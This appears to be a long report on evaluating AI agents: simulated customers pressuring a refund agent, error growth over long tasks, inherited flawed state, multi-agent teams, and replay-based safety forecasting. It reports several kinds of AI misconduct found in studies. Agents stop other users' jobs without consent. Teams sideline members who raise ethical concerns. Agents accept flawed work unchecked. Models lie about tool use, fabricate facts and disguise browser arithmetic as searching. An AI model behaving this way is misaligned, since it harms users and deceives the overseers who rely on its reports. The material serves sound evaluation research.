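The shop should start with a sample of real people who have a reason to press for a refund. It could assign each of 300 people a purchase that the policy excludes and let them keep any refund they obtain. If 20% press, the margin of error on that share is about 4.5 percentage points. But that is only 60 people, too few to measure a breach rate of 8%, because the margin would be about seven points. Asking another 600 people to press would reduce that margin to about two points. People told to press may be less inventive than those who choose to, so the shop should compare the two groups' tactics.

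Next, it can adjust the simulator until the simulator presses as often as people do, with similar tactics and similar success. The adjustment should use one part of the human conversations, and the result should be checked against the rest, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. To compare agents with less human testing, they also suggest running every task with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

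A simulator that matches today's average customer represents only one level of pressure. The shop should vary how cooperative the simulated customers are, from those who accept the first refusal to those who come back three times with new arguments. If each attempt succeeds 8% of the time, independently of the others, three attempts succeed about 22% of the time, so persistent customers can do more damage than the rate measured for one conversation suggests. After each change to the simulator's instructions, the shop should check its other behaviour again, because the attempt to make a simulator less cooperative turned out so badly.

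The test can then let the simulated customers learn over several rounds of requests, while the agent stays the same and keeps its notes. One group of customers remembers only its own conversations. A second can also read a forum where earlier customers describe what worked. A third, the control, reads a forum about a different agent. If breaches rise in all the groups, the customers may simply be getting better at arguing. If breaches rise more among customers who read about this agent, its own record is leading them to put more pressure on it, and the increases from round to round give a first estimate of the loop gain.

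Language models can read every post and copy a winning argument exactly, which most customers won't do, so the simulation is more useful for finding out what customers could learn than how fast they will learn it. To estimate the speed, the shop could invite some of its human testers back every few weeks and show them one another's successful conversations. It should replace testers who lose interest. In every round it should add up the cost of all concessions, including store credit and free replacements, in case customers switch from refunds to something else.

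The staff who review refunds need a separate test. The shop can slip a few forbidden refunds into their normal queue at random times, withhold the payments, and record how many the reviewers catch in the first hour of a shift, late in a shift and after several quiet weeks. The test should use the real reviewers at their usual pace, because a language model playing a reviewer may not reproduce the way boredom affects people.

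## Testing the agent on the consequences of its own actions

An agent's actions change what it encounters later, even when there are no customers or reviewers to react. For example, it may edit a file in step 3 and then read that file in step 40. Testers often measure accuracy one step at a time, on recorded situations, and then have to estimate how the agent will perform over a whole task.

### From one step to a hundred

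The simplest estimate treats the steps as independent. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 100-step task without a mistake with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s*, given an accuracy of *p* per step:

H = ln s / ln p.

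An agent with 99% per-step accuracy has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, while 99.9% accuracy gives it the same chance on a 693-step task. An improvement that barely changes a one-step score can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, which can make it far too pessimistic. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way.

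It also assumes that accuracy stays constant, which can make it too optimistic. Sinha's team gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the main comparison had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Bigger models handled long histories better, but wrong answers in the history still reduced their accuracy.

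This is a feedback loop involving only the model, whose own output returns as input. The effect did not appear in the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But a wrong total in this task never changes which word comes next, whereas in most real work a mistake changes the situation as well as the record of earlier answers.

### Why mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length

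Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed that problem for programs that learn to copy an expert from recordings. Let ε be the probability that the program makes a mistake in a situation the expert encountered, and T the number of steps. The first mistake may lead somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings offer no guidance, and in the worst case the program gets every remaining step wrong. This can begin at any of T steps, with probability ε each time, and cause at most T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

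T × ε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a different bound for a program whose error rate is ε in the situations that it brings about itself:

uTε.

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the cost is the number of times the agent departs from what the expert would do, *u* is at most 1 and the bound is 0.1 mistakes.

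The hundredfold difference depends on where ε was measured. An agent that errs in 0.1% of steps on the expert's path, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake, would make 4.9 mistakes on average over 100 steps. Its error rate in its own situations is therefore 4.9%, and the linear bound also gives 4.9 mistakes when ε is 4.9% instead of 0.1%. To average 0.1 mistakes, the agent has to be right 99.9% of the time in the situations it creates. Ross and Bagnell's later method, DAgger, trains the agent for those situations. It runs the agent, asks the expert what to do in each situation the agent reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again.

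The average also hides how uneven the results are. The imaginary agent makes no mistakes in about 90% of runs and about 51 in each of the others. If some mistakes can't be repaired, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, *u* can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 10.

Later research suggests that the quadratic bound often overstates error for agents that choose among separate options and understates it for those that make continuous adjustments, such as steering. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a different training objective can remove the harmful effect of task length when options are separate, but no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth in error when adjustments are continuous. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*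 (2025) finds that expert recordings with good coverage prevent this growth. In the simulated walking tasks of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), error depended strongly on task length after plain imitation and less so after DAgger. Language-model agents choose among separate words and commands, and developers often train them on their own attempts, so they may escape the worst case, but a tester can't tell whether they do from a one-step score.

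### What self-driving research found

The gap is best measured for self-driving cars, because researchers have put the same planners (programs that choose a car's path) through both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The older open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took in the recording. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* and concluded that this measure alone is limited evidence of safe driving, partly because it often fails to capture whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes.

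In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores from open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop scores come from Bench2Drive, a simulation of 220 short routes in which other traffic reacts to the car. Across seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, though the seven pairs of figures they print give −0.14. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller error should go with better driving, but with seven planners its magnitude would have to be about 0.79 or more to be statistically significant. The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score.

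A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, did much better. It follows the planned path for four seconds through recorded traffic and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with closed-loop driving scores was 0.90. With so few planners, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, and the closed-loop scores come from a simulator, not from roads. Still, NAVSIM recovered a good deal of information from recordings by changing only the scoring, so it is a good starting point for testers who can run only open-loop tests.

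The planner SafeDrive shows what NAVSIM still misses. It had the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and came third overall, but it was fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues blame its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. They also offer a candidate explanation, a "snowball effect", which they can't confirm with their data. A car that is slightly slow loses perhaps 2% of its score in a four-second clip, but on a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time.

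Recorded traffic also cannot respond to the planner. If the planner cuts in front of another car, that car continues along its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. If the planner brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may drive straight into it. In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 20 saved versions of their planner and found that those with better open-loop collision scores tended to do worse in the closed-loop test. They suggest the unresponsive traffic may be the reason. That is plausible, but overly cautious driving would produce the same pattern, and versions saved late in training may have differed little. Across the eight different planners, the correlation between collision score and driving score was positive, at 0.45. The collision score is a weak guide either way, and it remains unclear whether it is misleading.

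### What software agents inherit

Software agents also leave behind unfinished files, stored notes and altered records. Suppose the refund agent requests a refund from the payment service and the money goes out, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent treats the call as failed and tries again, the customer is paid twice but the file shows one payment, and the next conversation starts from that file.

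In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on leftovers of this kind. They had three inexpensive models attempt programming tasks and kept 198 results that the models submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. Five other agents then received the original request and the altered files, without being told about the earlier attempt. Their success rates were lower than from a clean start on the same tasks, by 21 to 54 percentage points for tasks in code repositories and by 21 to 35 points for tasks involving a whole machine.

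The inherited code was mostly right. In the repositories, the median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet in 59% to 88% of the failed runs there, the agent finished with the same tests failing as at the start, although it passed most of those tests when it began from clean files. One agent looked through the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents used the earlier work to decide what remained to be done and did not check it against the request.

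The models' ranking also changed. On the repository tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded more often than Qwen-3.8-Flash from a clean start (68.9% to 51.1%) but less often from flawed leftovers (15.4% to 30.6%). If a share *q* of real tasks start from flawed leftovers, their success rates in percent are 68.9 − 53.5*q* and 51.1 − 20.5*q*, respectively. GLM-5.3-Flash would therefore stay ahead unless more than about 54% of tasks started from flawed leftovers.

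These states were all wrong by design, so the falls don't measure the average effect of inheriting work. In Zhao and colleagues' relay, the second agent broke policy less often when it continued from the first agent's files. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) found that keeping state from earlier tasks helped all five research agents it tested progress faster on average, but did not consistently improve their final results. SWE-Residual also used work left by other models, and an agent may be better or worse at spotting its own mistakes.

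### When assumptions stop holding

An agent may also rely on an assumption that is no longer true, such as that it can write to a certain folder. To test this, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took successful runs, identified a condition that each relied on, and broke that condition while keeping the task solvable. The change is in place from the start, but the agent has to discover it while working. Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the easiest of three task sets and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the hardest.

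When the instructions described the change, the models recovered 72% of the loss on average. But noticing the change was often not enough. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of runs, compared with 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often retried what had already failed, which is how double payments happen. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 somewhat, because Singh and colleagues derived the changes from its runs and kept only tasks that it had solved at least once after the change.

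Some agents write a program and then leave it to run alone. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether such a program would detect that it had begun to fail. Agents first improved their programs over several rounds and, in the formats studied here, also wrote checks to run alongside them. The researchers then froze the programs, changed the environment, and counted a program as failing when its performance fell below half its original level. The results below are for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule is a simple alarm that goes off when a program's successes fall below half their usual number.

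| Setting | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Managing server capacity | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily reports from apps) | 28 | 89% | Not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In Seaquest, for example, one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never ran and raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero.

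Codex could repair most of these failures once it was called. It fixed 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest and every one in server management and AppWorld. In simulated ten-day deployments, Seaquest programs that failed after a change achieved 35% of their normal total if the agent was never called, 46% if calling it was left to their own checks, and 86% if it was called on the day of the change. A perfect repairer would have raised the 46% by only about one percentage point, because the checks often didn't call the agent at all.

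Instructions were part of the remedy. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models still missed 84% or more in AppWorld. The percentages for the smaller settings are imprecise. The outcome rule also works only where the program can detect whether it has succeeded. The refund agent is more like AppWorld in this respect, because a forbidden refund looks like any other completed payment.

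### Choosing run length, resets and starting states

In all of these experiments on software agents, the researchers chose the altered state, so the results are failure rates for a given situation, like the refund agent's 8% when customers press it. To predict the failure rate in deployment, a tester also needs to know how often the agent causes that situation, which requires runs in which the effects of its own actions accumulate.

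Such runs should be long enough for the slowest loop in the sandbox to repeat several times, and the tester should report errors by step as well as in total. If accuracy is lower at step 100 than at step 1, the tester can rerun the late steps with a corrected history to measure how much of the decline comes from the agent's own earlier mistakes. The tester also needs many runs, because the imaginary agent that never recovers goes wrong in only about one run in ten.

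How often to reset the environment is partly a practical question. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents on phones, where a full reset takes several minutes, so between tasks it only returns to the home screen and leaves files and the clipboard unchanged. It still does a full reset occasionally, because accumulated state can make tasks trivial, as when an agent is asked to create a folder that an earlier run already created. Standard tests of computer-use agents reset between tasks, but the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that agents in continuous use have to carry state across those resets.

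A tester who stops resetting between conversations should find out which kind of state matters, the environment's or the agent's memory. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compares matched runs that differ only in whether the agent can access what it stored earlier. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), set in the game Minecraft, separates what remains in the world from what the agent retains after the world resets. The refund shop could use both ideas by testing all four combinations of fresh or used customer files and agent memory on or off. Conversations in an unbroken chain affect one another, so 20 chains of 50 conversations may provide little more information than 20 independent observations.

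Long runs are expensive, but the tester can save states from them and start many short runs from each. A saved state has to include the agent's working context as well as the files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the two together because early errors can spread through both. If the tester restores only the files, the agent's context may still include changes that the files no longer contain. Most saved states should come from the agent's own runs, good and bad, in the proportions in which they arose. An expert can then judge what the agent does next, to measure its error rate in situations it created. States that the tester damages on purpose, for example by deleting a payment from a file, belong in a separate group because the tester decides how common they are.

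The two kinds of run then fit together. Suppose the refund agent breaks policy in 1.35% of conversations when the customer's file is correct and in 10% when it contains a wrong precedent. If chained runs show that 5% of files contain one after a simulated month, the forecast is

0.95 × 1.35% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 1.8%.

If the share reaches 30% after six months, the forecast rises to 3.9%, even though the agent is no worse in either situation. The shop should collect new states whenever it changes the agent, because the new version will leave different files behind. It can later take real starting states from a deployed agent's logs, and use a staged release to see how the agent does on long tasks outside the sandbox.

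## Testing the agent among other agents

In those experiments, the agents that inherited unfinished work encountered another agent's results only after that agent had stopped. Many deployed agents act at the same time as others, and testing one agent alone can then miss at least three problems. Copies of the agent may all make the same choice at once. Agents that serve different people may compete for something they share. In a team, each agent may leave a problem for another to deal with.

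### Copies that make the same choice

A choice that works for one agent can fail when every agent in a group makes it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job and one last chance to send it to either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight. A had recently recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. In some runs, the agents also saw a correct record that A had just processed a job. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's choices.

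Without the record, GPT-6.1 Sol sent nearly every job to B, and its groups finished 2.1 jobs on average. With the record, every agent chose A, and the groups finished six jobs but left B idle. Three other models also sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and finished about six jobs. They gained little or nothing from the record, because many of their agents had already chosen A without it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9. A lone agent with the same record would choose A, find room there and pass the test every time.

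If *m* agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of jobs finished is

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2).

This equals eight only when six or seven agents choose A. Agents with identical information can't agree on who goes where, so the best they can do is each choose A independently with a probability *p* of about 0.74. Six or seven agents then choose A only 54% of the time. The group finishes seven jobs in another 34% of cases and six or fewer in the remaining 12%, for an average of 7.40.

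Now suppose that agents still choose A 74% of the time, but all nine always choose together. The group finishes six jobs when they pick A and two when they pick B, so the average is

0.74 × 6 + 0.26 × 2 ≈ 5.0.

Each agent chooses A exactly as often as before, yet the group loses 2.4 jobs.

Ezaki and colleagues ran a test close to this comparison. They showed each agent a random number without explaining its purpose. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same numbers equally often, so only the grouping differed. Sol chose A in 160 of 216 decisions with common numbers and in 158 with different ones. But its groups finished 5.12 jobs with common numbers and 7.25 with different ones. Gemini's groups improved from 5.50 to 7.25. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*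 (2026), an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, had found a similar effect in groups of four, where reasoning agents turned a shared identifier into a unanimous choice.

Giving agents random numbers doesn't help every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept choosing A, GPT-6 Luna hardly changed, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a random number. Telling Haiku that nine agents were competing didn't help either. Haiku did better with an explicit rule that required agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and the others to choose A. Sol and Haiku both followed this rule exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs, slightly more than 7.40 because the numbers happened to be favourable. The agents can finish eight jobs every time only if something assigns the jobs to them.

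Choosing A together did no harm when only six jobs were waiting, or when the copies had a second chance to send them. Giving agents more information about each other can also make matters worse. In a version where both servers worked throughout, 16 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had just received. All 16 chose A, the ten it rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This resembles a feedback loop that corrects too strongly and overshoots. The jobs finished sooner when the agents couldn't see the counts.

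A tester doesn't always need nine agents to find this problem. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often an agent made each choice when given the same prompt, and used those frequencies to predict how many jobs a group would finish. Where choices varied, the predictions were off by 0.056 jobs on average. A tester can therefore learn a lot about how an agent's copies will perform together by repeating a test on one agent, if the tester records the agent's choices as well as whether it succeeds, and knows the capacity of the resource the copies will share.

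Shared weaknesses also limit how much copies can check one another. Suppose the refund shop has a second copy of its agent approve each refund, and each copy wrongly accepts 8% of the forbidden requests that customers press for. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each copy has an error rate *p* of 8%, the chance that both err on the same case is 0.64% if their errors are independent, 4.3% if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 8% if the copies always agree. The shop can measure *p* by testing each copy separately, but to measure ρ it has to give both copies the same cases. Correlation can also be mistaken for agents reacting to each other. Two German petrol stations with software from the same supplier might raise prices together even if neither program reacted to the other.

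### Agents that serve different people

Agents can also get in one another's way when they make different choices. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent against a single coordinator agent that served all the users. Its 77 scenarios covered four environments in which users needed the same limited resource. Researchers' agents shared a budget for overnight computing jobs, and programmers' agents shared the machines that check code before a release. Agents at a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced. Personal assistants arranged a joint food order or trip for which one user had made a particular request.

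The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another. For jobs and code, the score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible. For the other two, it is the share of patients or requests the agents handled successfully.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
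| Overnight jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistants | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The coordinator did better throughout, partly because it had all the information in one place. In half of the clinic scenarios, the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls, sometimes from relatives whose calls went to other agents. In those scenarios, GPT-5.6-sol's coordinator succeeded with 92.6% of patients and its team with 56.9%. When each patient explained everything in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%, and GPT-5.6-terra's coordinator and team did about equally well. For these two models, most of the gap came from splitting up the information.

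Opus 5's team, by contrast, trailed by 12 points even when each patient gave all the facts at once. It also succeeded more often when its agents couldn't message one another (81.0% versus 69.5%). The lack of messages may have done no harm in the clinic because the agents could still read shared patient notes. In the overnight jobs, however, Opus 5 teams without messages achieved only 7% of the best possible result.

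The causes differed between environments. In the overnight jobs, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually had higher total scores, so a tester who looked only at the total would have counted the interference as an improvement. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message had entered its context.

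A remedy helped only when it matched the cause. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders came out right. When one agent had sole control of the checkout, 47% came out right, compared with 46% when the researchers changed nothing. Without the unchanged rerun, a tester might have credited sole control with fixing almost half of the failures.

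In the overnight jobs, a lead agent helped teams of every size. But in the hardest code release, a lead with no guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. With a list of priorities and an instruction to drop the least important change, the team reached 95%. With the list alone and no lead, Opus 5 scored 97%, but Sonnet 5 scored only 67%. These last three figures come from about five runs each, so small differences between them mean little.

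### Problems that no agent takes up

A shared goal doesn't prevent failures of this kind. In one task from Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program that treated only 27 of them would cost

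(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The test measured which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coders that ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

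Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. A coder that keeps to its own part may never run the finished program, or may notice that the program misses patients but leave the problem to another agent. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for those three behaviours.

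That adjustment makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random and the model that labelled the transcripts knew how well each program had performed. Teams showed similar behaviour in another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, but that behaviour consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

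The evidence about remedies is stronger, because the researchers chose which teams received them. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Either measure alone helped less consistently. A group chat did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. To compare fairly with teams whose instructions mentioned safety more often, Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety.

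The project followed *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which had used the same two software tasks and ten requests for business advice. The requests were based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, such as discriminatory lending. With Opus 4.1, teams served the client's business goals better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics. In some teams, agents ignored colleagues that raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them.

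Single agents refused more requests outright, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explained only part of the difference between single agents and teams. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had written them also judged the teams' work less ethical.

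### Whether safe agents can make an unsafe team

These results show that a model can behave acceptably alone and worse in a team. They are sometimes summed up as a rule that safe agents do not compose into safe systems, but the same studies contain too many exceptions for that. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the business proposals shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sepsis task it shrank from 0.15 to 0.01, while in the news task it stayed at 0.14. They mostly found no gap with two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 already scored so low alone that a team had little room to do worse. The paper's original title said that AI organisations "are" less aligned, and the revised title more accurately says "can be".

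A model's result on one task is also a poor guide to its result on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task, at three points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. The gap also differed between teams when the model and patient data were the same. Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was about 15 points in Shen's experiment and five in Srinivasan's. Both groups chose tasks in which safety conflicts with another goal, so their figures don't show how often teams cause trouble in ordinary work. A developer who plans to deploy a team still has good reason to test that team, whatever its members scored alone.

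### Comparing several agents with one

When an agent fails in a team, the other agents may not be the cause. If each agent fails in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of nine independent agents fails is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. A tester who compared 8.6% with 1% might suspect that the agents were making one another worse, even though the rate is higher only because there are more agents.

Few security studies of multi-agent systems check whether an attack would work just as well on a single agent. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of these systems, 44 of which were mainly evaluations. A single-agent comparison was relevant to 21 of those, but only six included one. The other 15 showed only that an attack worked in a multi-agent system.

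As a control, one agent should get the same task, information, instructions and total computing budget as the team. If each of nine agents can use as much computing as the lone agent, the team has nine times the budget, which may explain any advantage. In the clinic, new instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's team from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator never received those instructions and might have done just as well with them.

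Suppose the refund shop divides the work between an agent that talks to the customer and another that approves refunds from a short summary. The pair breaks policy in 3.0% of conversations, compared with 1.35% for one agent that sees everything. The shop should also test one agent that has only the summary. If that agent breaks policy in 2.6% of conversations, missing information explains 1.25 of the 1.65 extra percentage points, leaving only 0.4 to be explained by how the two agents work together. The shop should then start by giving the approving agent the full conversation.

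Some failures, such as collusion, cannot occur with a single agent, so the tester has to keep the agents and change the relation between them. Yang and colleagues considered 36 evaluations suitable for this, and 12 of them did it. The random numbers in the server experiment are a good model, because regrouping the same prompts changed only whether the agents in a group shared an input. The tester should also calculate the margin of error from the number of groups rather than decisions, since the 216 decisions in that experiment came from only 24 groups.

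The shop can run all these comparisons only with agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems where several organisations agree on rules, and systems that nobody governs as a whole. The shop could arrange a joint test with its courier's agent, but it can't put every customer's personal assistant into its sandbox. It can use stand-ins built on several different models instead. It should also test a thousand stand-ins built on the same model, because they may all find the same argument for a refund on the same day.

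## Forecasting failure rates by replaying past deployments

A tester who simulates customers and their assistants has to guess how often each kind will appear. A company that already has a model in use can instead use replay, which means testing a new agent on situations recorded during an earlier deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

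### From old conversations to a forecast

Their method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
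4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix how to measure each one, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

A language model judges only the last response, using a written instruction for each kind of failure. Fixing the instructions in step 4 stops anyone from adjusting them to suit the results. The opening of the conversation, which the tester keeps, may contain many exchanges.

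Let r(X → Y) be the failure rate when model X answers openings from model Y's deployment. The forecast for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, was r(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.2 was its predecessor.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, it forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The team registered its first forecasts in early March, improved its software after the release, and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. All the forecasts leave out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, where agents probably do much of their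 work.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses hard prompts, which OpenAI takes from past conversations that led models to misbehave. The other assumes that each failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model.

Replay was good at predicting whether failure rates would rise or fall. Across three launches, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so comparing the models could not predict a rise or a fall. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and hard prompts in seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

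Across 60 pairs, forecast and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any forecast that gets the order of the failure types roughly right will score well on this measure, because some types are a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is also about the same for both, a factor of roughly 1.5.

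The table gives five of the 20 kinds, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The registered test scored each forecast by the probability it gave the observed count. Replay beat the assumption of unchanged rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure but did slightly worse on average. Common failures affect the score most, and the good forecast for lying about tools almost exactly cancelled the bad one for fabricated facts. Replay also beat the hard-prompt estimates for six of nine kinds, but the team doesn't count that as confirmation because it corrected an error in those estimates after seeing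 the outcomes.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay had a smaller error than the old rate for eight of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the other nine. The first figure makes replay look better than it is, because using the old rate assumes no change and is bound to do badly in cases selected for having changed. Nobody knows before release which cases those will be. Still, the old rate can never predict a change, while replay predicted that lying about tools would triple. I would start from the old rate and investigate when replay predicts a large change.

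The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was about 21 times the forecast. It was triple GPT-5.2's rate, although the forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear.

Replay may be better at revealing that such a failure exists. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that the automatic search in step 3 would have caught it before that model's release. This is only one retrospective success, and the failure was fairly common. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), these experiments could not measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

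### Changed inputs or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users write different things from the old model's users. It can also be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

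r(5.4 → 5.2) / actual rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / actual rate].

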